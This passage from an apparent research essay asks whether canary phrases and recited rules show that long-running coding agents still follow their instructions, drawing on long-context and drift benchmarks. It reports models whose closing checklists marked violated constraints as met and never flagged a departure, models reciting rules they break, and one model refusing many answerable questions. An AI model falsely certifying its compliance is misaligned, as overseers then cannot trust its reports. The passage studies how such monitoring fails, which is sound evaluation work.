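AgentsRoom argues instead that a model under pressure drops whatever is least important, regardless of difficulty. The closest test of this comes from tasks that Vasileva deliberately made impossible. When models had too many constraints to satisfy, they generally kept the easy ones and dropped the hard ones. When two constraints directly contradicted each other, models sometimes kept the harder one and dropped the easier one. For example, when asked to rank animals without using the letter r, even though every animal's name contained it, they got the ranking right in 33% of cases and avoided the letter in 7%.

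This partly supports the idea that a model protects the main task at the expense of a trivial rule, but the evidence comes from only three versions of the task. The contradiction also forced the model to choose, whereas an agent can normally do its work and add a greeting. The models were never told in these experiments that some instructions mattered more than others, so AgentsRoom's claim about importance remains largely untested.

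### Answer tags as an accidental marker

Vasileva's experiment included a rule much like a format invariant: models had to put their final text between a pair of answer tags so that the checking software could find it. Twelve of the 15 models did so at least 90% of the time, including many that regularly failed the constraints on the text itself.

The Llama models used the tags every time, but Llama 3.1 405B met only 46% of the constraints and met all of them in only 12% of tasks. In the other 88%, it used the tags but failed at least one constraint, so for this model the tags were no evidence that it had followed its other instructions.

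The three exceptions were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which used the tags 47%, 67% and 73% of the time. When their tags were missing, the constraints tended to fail together, which makes missing tags look like a useful warning, but some of that link came from the scoring. Without tags, the software checked the entire output, including any reasoning the model had written before its answer, so a correct answer could fail because the reasoning contained a forbidden letter or too many sentences.

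But some of the link between the failures was probably real. Vasileva reports that models that reason at length sometimes ran out of output tokens. With a higher token limit, DeepSeek's rate of complete success first fell below half at five constraints instead of three. A model that runs out of tokens can lose both the closing tag and part of the answer, so the two failures share a cause. In that case, the missing tag is a good sign that the reply is unfinished, but it isn't evidence of whether the model can still read its instructions.

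### From single replies to long sessions

These correlations come from single short replies, each written right after the model read all its constraints in one prompt. In a long session, the instructions may be tens of thousands of tokens back, and the correlation could be higher or lower. Compaction can remove several instructions together, which would make their failures coincide more often. But the agent can also keep copying the marker from its own earlier replies after it has stopped following other rules, and then the failures would coincide less often.

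One test using conversations suggests that failures to follow different instructions share a cause. Kutomanov describes MMMT-IF, in which users add formatting rules over a conversation of up to 20 turns. On average, three models followed 81% of the current rules at the first turn and 64% at the last. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised the average by 22 points. So part of the difficulty was finding rules scattered through the conversation, which could affect several rules at once. But the averages don't show whether the rules failed in the same replies or in different ones, and a marker's value depends on this.

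In Vasileva's retry experiment, three models each got five attempts at the same task, and a task counted as a success if any attempt met every constraint. Retrying helped only about two-fifths as much as it would have if the attempts had been independent, because the models kept making the same mistakes. Within a reply, one constraint's failure only weakly predicted another's, but a model that failed a task once was likely to fail it again. If markers follow the same pattern, that is another reason to expect missed greetings to cluster.

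None of the experiments in this section tracked both a marker and a substantive rule through the same long sessions. McMillan's comparison of missing comments with test results came closest, but it was inconclusive.

Users can measure phi for their own agent if a script can check one of its rules, such as "never edit files in this folder without asking". For each reply in which the rule applies, the script records whether the marker is present and whether the agent kept the rule, then tallies the results in a two-by-two table. An 80% chance of detecting a link at the usual 5% significance level requires roughly 7.85/φ² independent replies. That is about 30 replies for a phi of 0.5 and about 1,750 for a phi of 0.067.

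## Is finding a phrase in a long context a sign that the model can use the rest?

By reply 71 of the payroll session, the agent's context may hold 100,000 tokens of source code and test logs. If the agent still puts "Mr Tinkleberry" at the top of its reply, a user who relies on markers may infer that it can probably still use the rest of that text. Long-context benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions about long inputs, can test this inference because researchers have given the same models both simple lookups and harder questions on inputs of the same length.

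### A marker as a needle

The best-known long-context test is the needle in a haystack. A tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long document of unrelated text and asks the model about it. In one example from *Context Rot* (2025), a report by Chroma, which makes search software for AI applications, the needle is that the best writing tip from a college classmate was to write every week. The question is what the best writing advice from a college classmate was. The needle and the question share most of their words, so the model only has to find the matching sentence and copy the end of it.

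Repeating a canary phrase is much the same task. The model has to find one short item and copy it word for word, and everything else in the context is irrelevant. The name is even easier to find than a needle, because 70 earlier replies contain it.

The question in a needle test tells the model what to look for, but no message asks for the marker. At reply 71, the programmer's latest message might be "run the tests again", which has nothing to do with names, and the model still has to apply its standing instruction. A perfect needle score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will keep using a marker. McMillan's agents often left out their comment even when the rules file was short.

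Other standing instructions need even more than this. To follow "ask before deleting anything", the agent has to recognize when it is about to delete something. The command `git clean` deletes files, but the word "delete" doesn't appear in it.

### Tests that need more than a lookup

NoLiMa, short for "no literal matching", removes the words that the question and the needle share. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. NoLiMa therefore tests general knowledge as well as whether a model can find a fact by its meaning. According to Chroma, 72.4% of NoLiMa's question-needle pairs require facts from outside the text.

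Small models do much worse at this than at ordinary lookups. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B's score on NoLiMa fell from 36.7% to 17.2% as the context grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, while its score on QA-1, a question-answering task, fell only from 86.4% to 77.0%. Adjusting how the model handles positions in the text raised its NoLiMa score at 32,000 tokens to 29.1%, so the model was capable of finding some of the answers it had missed.

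A right answer doesn't prove that a model used the needle, since it could be a guess. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts NoLiMa so that the model must also cite the sentence that supports its answer, but a marker includes no such citation.

RULER is a set of 13 tasks that mostly measure retrieval, with some tracking and counting. Eight are versions of the needle test. In another, the model tracks variables through the text. For example, one line sets X1 to 12345, a much later line sets X2 equal to X1, and the model must list every variable with the value 12345. In other tasks, the model finds the most common words in a long list or answers questions from documents.

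An average RULER score can hide large differences between tasks. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) trained a small model to divide a long document among copies of itself, each limited to 8,000 tokens of context. As documents grew from 10,000 to 320,000 tokens, the model's average RULER score fell only from 94.9% to 85.8%. It scored 100% on the needle tasks at every length, but its score for finding the most common words fell from 100% to 18%. Sandlund attributes that drop to the way the model combined results from different parts of the document. Each task had only five questions at each length, but the drop is far too large to be a rounding effect.

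In multi-round coreference resolution (MRCR), the model has to pick one item from several similar ones in a long conversation. For example, the user may have asked for several poems on the same topic, and the model must reproduce the second. OpenAI's version has two, four or eight such items. The task measures whether a model can tell near-duplicates apart and keep track of their order. A coding agent needs this ability when its context contains eight versions of the same configuration file.

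*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of questions whose answers can depend on most of the input. One part, OOLONG-synth, uses lists of short texts, each with a date and a user ID. The texts might be phone messages, and the question might be how many are spam. The messages have no labels, so the model has to judge each one and then combine its judgments, which is called aggregation. By the paper's figures for message length, a 128,000-token input would hold more than 2,000 messages.

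Numerical answers earn partial credit:

score = 0.75^|correct answer − model's answer|

An answer off by one scores 0.75, and one off by ten scores about 0.06. The other part, OOLONG-real, uses transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, and a typical question is how many dice rolls an episode contained.

On OOLONG-synth, the score of the strongest model tested, Gemini 3 Pro, fell from 90.9% at 8,000 tokens to 62.4% at 128,000, and GPT-5's fell from 85.6% to 46.4%. Supplying the correct labels for individual messages raised the scores of four models by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, so judging those messages wasn't the main difficulty. On OOLONG-real, GPT-5 scored 16 to 18 points lower when it used a search tool on the transcripts than when it received them in full.

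Finding text is also different from noticing that text is missing. In *AbsenceBench*, Willison describes a 2025 test in which a model receives a text and a copy with parts removed, and must identify the missing parts. One version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 96.0% on sequences but only 40.0% on code changes from GitHub. A programmer relies on this skill when asking an agent to check whether a rewrite of the payroll module dropped a step.

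### Context rot in the models of 2025

In July 2025, Chroma tested 18 models to find out how input length affects performance when the task stays equally hard. It kept the needle and the question the same and added irrelevant text. The models did well on short inputs, but their scores fell as the input grew. The needle's position made no notable difference.

Scores fell faster when the needle was less similar to the question. Chroma wrote eight needles for each question and measured similarity with embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. Embeddings capture more than shared words, so the experiment doesn't isolate word overlap, but a question and needle that use the same words will usually have similar embeddings.

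Adding a single distractor, a sentence on the same topic that doesn't answer the question, also lowered scores. For the question about the classmate's advice, one of the distractors was a tip from a college professor. Four distractors lowered scores further, and the effect grew with the length of the input.

These results suggest that a good marker is an unusually easy needle to find. A marker that the model would never write by default has few distractors. Nothing else in the payroll session resembles "Mr Tinkleberry", but the rule about rounding in the payroll module could have many distractors, such as a comment about rounding invoices or a rounding error in a log. A model could lose track of which statement applies to payroll long before it had trouble finding the name.

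Chroma also had models copy a long row of one repeated word with a single variation, such as "apples" in a row of "apple". Every model became less accurate as the row grew. At about 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B sometimes stopped copying and wrote that it needed to take a break and perhaps go to the beach, a failure that a reader would notice without a marker.

### Retrieval and aggregation at the same length

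Chroma's results are partly out of date because retrieval has improved greatly. *Long Context Benchmarks*, a survey from March 2026, reports that GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on MRCR with eight similar items and between 512,000 and a million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, an announcement from later that year, reports scores of 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra. Between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, Astra scored 100%. Willison suggested that OpenAI might have overcome one of the field's ongoing challenges.

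That seems right for retrieval. But OpenAI's announcement gives no aggregation score for Astra, so it doesn't show whether the model combines information as well as it finds it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 doesn't give one either. Its long-context section reports one test, ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program from its documentation and a compiled copy. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden tests, in sessions that used up to a million tokens. Anthropic considers this a strong measure of long-context coding, and it is closer to real work than any needle test. But a single score for all lengths can't show whether performance declined as sessions grew.

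The clearest comparison at matched lengths is for GPT-5.4, which Sandlund tested on both RULER and OOLONG-synth:

| Document length in tokens | RULER | OOLONG-synth | Random guessing on OOLONG-synth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95.4% | 71.8% | 22.6% |
| 20,000 | 93.8% | 66.6% | 22.5% |
| 40,000 | 95.4% | 60.0% | 18.4% |
| 80,000 | 95.4% | 53.9% | 18.1% |
| 160,000 | 92.9% | 55.6% | 19.1% |
| 320,000 | 95.4% | 47.9% | 16.1% |

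The model scored the same on RULER at 320,000 tokens as at 10,000, but its OOLONG-synth score fell by a third, so the gap between them grew from about 24 points to about 48. The benchmarks use different scoring, so the growth of the gap is more informative than its size at any one length.

Sandlund used only 30 OOLONG-synth questions at each length, and 65 for RULER. The fall in the OOLONG-synth score is about twice its standard error, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. Bertsch and colleagues found the same kind of decline in other models with 400 questions at each length, which makes chance even less likely.

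Only partial comparisons are available for newer models. Agentpedia, a website about AI models, quotes scores for Claude Mythos 5 from Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026). The test, GraphWalks, fills the context with a network of linked points. In the easier task, the model lists every point that links directly to a given one, and Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 at a million tokens. In the harder task, the model follows links outward from a starting point, and Mythos 5 scored 79.4 at the same length, down from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens. Part of this decline may come from the task itself because, as Chroma points out, a longer GraphWalks input also means a larger network to search.

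A model can also do badly without getting much worse as the context grows. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tests reasoning about real-world networks mixed with distracting text. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% at 200,000, 500,000 and 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. For Luna at least, the reasoning appears to be a bigger obstacle than the length of the context.

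The size of the gap for the best models of late 2026 is unknown. Retrieval scores alone can't measure it, because a model can get better at retrieval and worse at aggregation. Bertsch and colleagues note that GPT-5.2 did very well on MRCR, yet it scored 61.8% on OOLONG-synth at 8,000 tokens, well below the older GPT-5's 85.6%.

Much of that drop came from refusals. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions and got 52.8% of those right, or about 17% of all questions. GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% of those right, or about 37% of all questions. GPT-5.2 may have been able to answer more questions than it tried, so a low aggregation score doesn't always mean that the model lacks the ability.

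Dai and Fan's counting results give another reason to doubt that newer models have closed the gap, because even Claude Fable 5 lost count within a tiny part of its million-token context window.

### When the relevant text has already been found

A model might do worse in a long context only because it fails to find the relevant passage. If so, better retrieval would solve the problem, and a marker that tested retrieval would test the ability that is failing.

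Chroma tested models on 306 questions about chat histories, once with the full history (about 113,000 tokens on average) and once with only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). All the models did better with the short version. Reasoning before answering helped in both conditions but didn't close the gap. When asked how many days passed between two gardening events, Claude Sonnet 4 with the full history replied that the history didn't give the dates, although it did.

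This comparison mixes two failures, since a model given the full history may fail to find the relevant parts or fail to use them. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) separates the two and reports that longer inputs lowered performance even when models retrieved the relevant information perfectly. An agent with a long context could therefore find the rule about payroll rounding and still be worse at judging whether its latest change breaks it than it would be with a shorter one.

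Adding irrelevant text can also change individual answers while the average score stays stable, according to *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026). If as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong, the average stays the same, but a user who depends on one particular answer may still get a different one.

If length itself does harm, models should sometimes do better with less text. Sandlund's small model roughly matched GPT-5.4 on OOLONG-synth at 80,000 and 320,000 tokens, although each of its copies had only 8,000 tokens of context. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports a similar result for coding agents whose harness used compaction to keep their contexts short. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, GPT-5.6 Sol did at least as well as usual under every limit tested, and up to 4.4 points better. Claude Opus 4.5 gained up to 4.8 points and did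 worse only under the tightest limit, 16,000 tokens, where it lost 1.2. Compaction changes the content of the context as well as its length, so we can't attribute all of these gains to length.

### What a correct marker implies

Suppose a marker were as reliable as GPT-5.4's answers on RULER, appearing 95.4% of the time at both 10,000 and 320,000 tokens. The ratio used for watchdogs would then be:

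P(marker appears | 10,000 tokens) / P(marker appears | 320,000 tokens) = 0.954 / 0.954 = 1

The marker would appear equally often at the length where the model scored 72% on aggregation and at the length where it scored 48%, so its presence would not indicate the decline.

In the payroll session, "Done, Mr Tinkleberry" after 100,000 tokens shows that the model can still reproduce one exact phrase, either from the instruction or from an earlier reply. This is modest evidence that it could find another distinctive phrase if asked. It is much weaker evidence that the agent will connect a failing test about overtime pay with the rule about rounding, since the two may share no words. It is almost no evidence that the agent can correctly report how many of the project's functions still use the old rounding method, because that answer depends on text throughout the context.

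A correct marker becomes less informative as models get better at retrieval. GPT-5.4 failed most MRCR questions beyond 512,000 tokens, so a marker that depended on the same ability would often have been missing in contexts that long. GPT-6 Astra would almost always produce the same marker, whether or not it could combine what it had read.

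## Can a model keep its markers and recite its rules while its work drifts?

An agent can recite its rules correctly and still break them. At reply 71 of the payroll session, a programmer who doubts that a greeting proves much might ask the agent to list its standing instructions. This restatement probe looks like a stronger check than the name, because the agent has to reproduce every rule instead of one phrase. The agent might list all three correctly (use the name, ask before deleting anything, leave the rounding alone) and still change the rounding.

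Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, measured how often models do this. The study's benchmark, DriftBench, has 38 research briefs from 24 fields. Each brief gives a research question, five to eight hard constraints, such as a budget limit or a minimum sample size, and three to five banned moves. The model must write a research proposal that respects them all. Kruthof chose this task because no test exposes a broken constraint, and a plan that exceeds its budget still reads as complete. The payroll agent's rounding rule is similar, since the tests pass even when the agent breaks it.

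Seven models worked through every brief under four conditions, normally twice each, which gave 2,116 usable runs:

- Single reply: the model writes one proposal.
- Neutral: over six turns, the user mostly just says "Continue."
- Pressure: over six turns, the user asks for a more novel proposal, then a stronger design, one more component and a tighter causal story, and finally the finished proposal.
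- Checkpointed: the user applies the same pressure, but the model has to reflect on the brief after turns 2 and 4.

The system prompt told the models to track the constraints, refuse any change that would break one, and end every answer with a checklist of them, so a model that kept to its brief would not have been disobeying the user.

### Correct recitation, departing proposals

After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and asked the model there to reproduce the objective, the constraints and the banned moves word for word. The answer never entered the main conversation, so it could not serve as a reminder. Because the brief was still in the context, the probe tested whether the model could read out its rules rather than whether it remembered them.

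A run counts as "knows but violates" if it meets two conditions. The last probe must reproduce at least 80% of the constraints and banned moves, and a judge model must give the final proposal less than 4 out of 4 for adherence. A score of 4 means that the proposal fully respects every constraint. Two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judged the same proposals. The results under pressure were:

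| Model | "Knows but violates", judged by Opus 4.6 | "Knows but violates", judged by GPT-5.4 | Share of constraints not satisfied (Opus 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% | 7.6% |
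| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% | 15.2% |

The models almost always recited their rules successfully. All 1,423 final probes that ran to completion passed the 80% mark. An output limit cut off many of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but those probes all passed when Kruthof reran them with a higher limit. A stricter grader, which accepted only exact wording, changed the outcome of one probe in 304.

The ratio used for watchdogs is therefore easy to work out:

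P(correct recitation | proposal follows the brief) / P(correct recitation | proposal departs from it) = 1/1 = 1

In these runs, reciting the rules correctly was no evidence that the proposal followed the brief, though it could still be good evidence that the rules were in the context.

The number of turns wasn't the main problem either. Under the mixed judging that covers all four conditions, 33% of single replies fell short of full adherence, compared with 31% of neutral conversations and 53% of conversations with pressure. Six turns of "Continue" did no measurable harm overall, but six turns of requests for improvement did. Someone using a marker to detect an overly long context would therefore be looking for the wrong cause.

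### One brief from start to finish

Kruthof follows one run in detail. The brief is to determine whether vaccine hesitancy in US counties before a season predicts the peak of measles outbreaks. One of its six constraints excludes counties with fewer than 10,000 residents.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's first proposal ruled out only counties with fewer than 1,000. Over the next four turns, the model added a new statistical design, a permutation test and other refinements but never corrected the threshold. In the checklist at the end of its final proposal, it restated the constraint with the wrong figure and marked it "Yes".

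When probed after turn 5, the model recited all six constraints and all three banned moves exactly, including the figure of 10,000. After turns 2 and 4 it had given 1,000 instead, perhaps because it copied the figure from its own proposals. Those two recitations would still have passed the 80% mark, since eight of the nine items were right. A user who skims a recitation could easily miss that the one wrong item is the rule the agent is breaking.

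The judges rated the error's severity inconsistently. Opus 4.6 gave the proposal a score of 3 for adherence, treating its handling of the constraint as ambiguous. When it checked the constraints one at a time, it classified the same error as a clear violation, as did GPT-5.4 in a separate audit.

The error appeared in the first reply, before the user had applied any pressure. This run therefore illustrates a failure that recitation did not reveal, but it is a poor example of drift.

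### A checklist that never reported a problem

The closing checklist is the most demanding kind of format invariant. It covers every rule, which a greeting does not. It is also a standing instruction, unlike a restatement probe, although the user also asked for it in the last request of each conversation.

Kruthof looked at 282 cases in which one of five commercial models departed from a constraint. The constraint appeared in the final checklist in 229 of them. The models marked it as met in 223, sometimes with a hedge, gave no verdict in the other six, and never reported a departure. The 53 cases where it was missing from the checklist all came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose answers often hit an output limit. The other four models included it in all 155 of their cases.

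The models also flagged none of the 4,052 constraints they had satisfied and listed. A checklist that never flags a problem can't separate good work from bad, however complete it looks. If the payroll agent closed its reply with "Rounding unchanged: yes", a programmer would need to compare the code with the earlier version to know whether that was true.

Some of the 223 ticks may have been correct, because the departures the judge found are open to dispute. When Opus 4.6 reviewed 50 of them without seeing the earlier verdicts, it found a departure in only six, found none in 19 and called the rest unclear, even though it had made 27 of the 50 original judgments. Many were claims that could not be checked from the text, such as a budget marked as met without a breakdown. But the pattern was the same for the 14 departures that the judge considered outright violations. Seven of them appeared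 in a checklist, and the models flagged none.

### How serious were the departures?

Llama 3.3 70B failed to satisfy about 15% of the constraints, or roughly one per brief. Its "knows but violates" rate is as high as 93.4% because a run counts if even one constraint is stretched, meaning that the proposal pushes it to its limit or handles it ambiguously. Under the Opus judge, 91% of the "knows but violates" runs scored 3, the score for runs with something stretched but nothing clearly broken.

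The percentages also depend heavily on the judge. GPT-5.4 scored the same proposals about half a point lower than Opus did, and because most scores were 3 or 4, on either side of the cutoff, that difference moved many runs across it. The effect of pressure depended much less on the judge. Average adherence fell by about a third of a point under both (3.77 to 3.45 with Opus, 3.24 to 2.90 with GPT-5.4). We can therefore be fairly confident that pressure made adherence worse, but not that a given model departs from its brief in 75% of conversations.

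Human raters were stricter than the judge. On 486 constraint checks that both had made, the raters found 61 constraints stretched or violated, and the judge found 26. The raters called 27 of their 61 outright violations, while the judge found no outright violations. The raters found at least one violation in 15 of 41 proposals written under pressure and in 2 of 26 single replies. They varied widely, though, with individual raters finding between 15 and 86 violations in a set of 55 proposals. The judge also saw the proposals' closing checklist, which the raters did not, and the models' claims of compliance may have made it more lenient.

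The rates don't measure drift alone, either, because a model that gets a constraint wrong in its first reply and never fixes it also counts as knowing but violating, as in the measles study. Comparing the pressure runs with the single replies shows how much of the problem develops during a conversation. GPT-5.4's average adherence was barely different in the pressure runs, while Llama's was 0.7 points lower.

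Finally, the conversations lasted only six turns, and the longest context filled only 6.3% of a model's window, so the experiment can't show what happens at reply 71 of a coding session. The short context does help rule out the explanation that a model lost track of its brief, especially since the model could still recite it.

Kruthof also tried ten coding tasks, with inconclusive results. Flash-Lite fell short in 16 of 20 conversations with pressure, but it had already fallen short in 19 of 20 single replies, so there was little room for drift. All departures in the coding tasks were stretches.

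### Does reciting the rules help the model follow them?

Making a model review its brief during the conversation (the checkpointed condition) helped some models. Qwen's "knows but violates" rate fell from 55.4% to 36.0%, but Llama's barely changed, from 93.4% to 92.1%. If the models had lost track of the brief, a reminder should have helped more consistently.

In another test, a separate monitor did not solve the problem either. GPT-5.4-mini checked the proposal after each of the first five turns and, when it found a clear violation, warned the model and named the broken constraint. Flash-Lite's rate fell from 76.3% to 50.0%, but Sonnet, Llama and Qwen showed no detectable change. Each model had only one run per brief, so the test could have missed modest improvements.

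### Do required actions outlast prohibitions?

DriftBench had no canary phrase. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison between markers and other rules. The agent had to investigate a simulated fault in a web application. At turn 2, it read a policy file with eight rules about the form of its replies. Three required actions that would make good markers: begin with "STATUS:", include the incident number INC-08453, and end with "[AUDIT-OK]". The other five were prohibitions.

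The user then mostly told the agent to continue. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, depending on the trial, the user asked for a detailed summary of the incident, and a script checked it against all eight rules. Gamage ran 4,416 trials on 12 models but recorded the results for each rule in only four. This table gives their compliance at turns 5 and 25, with 30 trials behind each figure:

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 | Gemma 4 31B |
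|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| End with "[AUDIT-OK]" | 100% → 100% | 43% → 87% | 47% → 33% | 100% → 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 77% → 63% | 60% → 10% | 100% → 100% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% |
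| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% |
| No headers | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Never write "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

Mistral's results show how a marker can fail as a monitor. At turn 13, the model included the incident number in every summary but used forbidden bullet points in 63% of them. The number's presence therefore gave no information about whether a summary followed the bullet-point rule.

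Most of the decline in Gamage's table is in compliance with the ban on bullet points, though Mistral's compliance with the ban on code blocks also fell. The other prohibitions mostly stayed above 90%, so the table supports a narrower claim than Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions decay while requirements persist. Qwen left out the required closing tag in more than half of its summaries at every depth. By turn 25, it followed the three requirements 78% of the time on average and the five prohibitions 79%. Gemma followed every rule throughout.

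Gamage argues that difficulty can't explain the gap, because the study rates both stating the incident number and avoiding bullet points as hard. That rating is questionable, because copying a fixed number once is a small task, while models tend to use bullet points in texts like long incident summaries.

DriftBench also gives a reason for caution. Kruthof had a model sort the constraints into eight types, and proposals departed from prohibitions least often, in 2.5% of checks. They departed most often from limits on resources such as budgets, in 19.8% of checks, although there were only seven of these limits. A user who keeps asking for another component encourages the model to exceed the budget, much as a request for a long summary encourages bullet points. Drift may depend more on what the latest request encourages than on whether a rule says "do" or "don't".

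The first row is the most useful for judging markers, because "STATUS:" is effectively an opening canary phrase. From turn 10 onward, all four models included it in every trial. The closing tag was much less dependable, which fits the earlier finding in *Did You Forget What I Asked?* that models most often fail instructions about the end of a reply. But the closing tag wasn't a better alarm, since Qwen's compliance with the ban on bullet points fell by 50 points between turns 5 and 25, while its use of the tag fell by 14.

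### Why an opening marker can outlast other rules

A marker can last longer than a rule against bullet points partly because the model has fewer chances to get it wrong, as in Vasileva's single-reply tests. The model writes "STATUS:" once per reply but could start a bullet point on any line. Suppose a summary has 40 such lines, and the chance of a bullet point on each is independent of the others. If the model avoids one 99.2% of the time, 73% of its summaries will have no bullet points (0.992^40). If that rate falls to 96.1%, only 20% will. Mistral's rates of bullet-free summaries at turns 5 and 25 were 73% and 20%. A marker that the model writes once per reply would, after the same decline, still appear in about 96% of replies.

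The lines aren't independent, since a model that has written one bullet point will probably write more. Still, the calculation shows how a small loss of reliability can greatly reduce compliance with a rule that applies throughout a reply while hardly affecting the marker at the top.

The other reason is copying. The agent can copy "STATUS:" from its earlier replies, but those replies contain no sign of the ban on bullet points. Copying can also make violations persist, because bullet points the agent used at turn 10 are still in its context at turn 16. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate copying from a weakening of the original instruction. He suggests testing models late in a conversation with an artificial history in which every earlier reply follows the rules.

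Copying might also explain the result for the closing tag. If Qwen often left the tag out from the start, its earlier replies contained few examples of it to copy. Gamage instead suggests that the tag leaves no visible trace in the output, which is puzzling because it is ordinary text like the other two markers.

The payroll rule about rounding resembles the ban on bullet points, since it applies to every edit and leaves no text to copy. But the rounding rule isn't about formatting, and Gamage notes that nobody has tested whether rules with real consequences, such as a ban on revealing passwords, weaken at the same rate as formatting rules.

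### Measuring and explaining instruction drift

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of decline well before coding agents ran for hours. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." To test whether a copy still followed its prompt, rather than whether it could recite it, they went back to each round, replaced the last message with a test question, and scored the answer with a short program.

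LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 followed their prompts less and less within the eight rounds. The LLaMA model also began to follow the other chatbot's instructions, which it had not been given but could infer from that chatbot's messages.

Li and colleagues suspected that attention caused the drift. If a model spread its attention evenly, a system prompt of 100 tokens would get 10% of it after 1,000 tokens and 2.5% after 4,000. In one attention head of a smaller LLaMA model, the prompt's share instead stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns.

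They report that the two happen together, and offer attention decay as a hypothesis about the cause. They also tested a remedy that raises the prompt's share of attention from π to π^*k*, with *k* between 0 and 1. If *k* is 0.5, for example, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The model then followed its prompt better but scored lower on a test of general knowledge. So extra attention can strengthen an instruction, but this doesn't prove that lost attention had weakened it. Gamage also blames attention, but couldn't observe it in the models tested.

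Attention decay is compatible with the near-perfect rule recitation in DriftBench if attention depends on the request. A question about the rules would direct the model's attention to them, while a request for a more novel proposal would direct it elsewhere. Kruthof leaves the cause of the drift open, but mentions that models may prioritize the latest instruction, try to please the user or aim for an impressive result.

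### If an instruction only half works

*DIAL*, a paper from October 2026, offers a way to think about an instruction that has weakened without disappearing. *DIAL* (2026) builds on a method that calculates the model's next-token probabilities twice, with and without the instruction, and blends them:

*p*_α(token) ∝ *p*_without(token)^(1−α) × *p*_with(token)^α

At α = 1 the instruction has its normal effect, and at α = 0 it has none. On a standard set of prompts with instructions that code can check, Gemma-2-9B followed every instruction in 72.5% of prompts at α = 1 and 21.4% at α = 0.5, so halving α cut compliance by much more than half. Without the instructions, its responses still met all of them in 9.6% of prompts.

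Nobody has shown that dilution in a long session works like this blend, but supposing that it does gives a useful comparison. Treat each rule as a yes-or-no choice that the agent gets right 99% of the time when the instruction has its full effect. The second column contains illustrative guesses:

| Rule | Followed with no instruction | Followed at half strength (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Use the name, no earlier replies to copy | 0.1% | 24% |
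| Leave the rounding alone, though the tests would pass if it changed | 5% | 70% |
| Use the name, after 70 replies that used it | 95% | 98% |

When there are no earlier marked replies to copy, the model drops the name long before it breaks the rule about rounding. This would support juliusbrussee's claim that the canary "dies first", because a phrase that the model would never write by default depends entirely on the instruction. After 70 marked replies, the rule about rounding fails first, because the model can copy the name with little reliance on the instruction but still relies on it to follow the rule.

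*DIAL* notes that an instruction given once tends to lose its effect as a conversation grows. To control how strongly a model follows an instruction, it trains a small add-on that reapplies the instruction at every token, and it reports an advantage in conversations with several turns. A marker that a harness maintained this way would be about as uninformative as a JSON field that the harness enforces, because it would no longer depend on the text in the context.

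### Drift without a long conversation

Some failures occur even in very short conversations. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete task instructions into pieces that a simulated user revealed over several turns. In one experiment, they split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. Both models tested got lost even with two pieces. Their best results were only slightly worse than with the complete instructions, but quality varied much more between attempts.

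A programmer does something similar by asking for a faster payroll module and mentioning the rounding rule only after seeing the first version. The agent might then build on a design that already breaks the rule, even though the conversation would be only two turns old and the agent would have no trouble with the name.

If drift grew steadily, a marker might at least lapse once the drift became severe. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that it can level off instead. At each turn, they compared a model's next-token probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, which served as a reference for good behavior. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

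*D* = Σ *q*(token) × log(*q*(token) / *p*(token))

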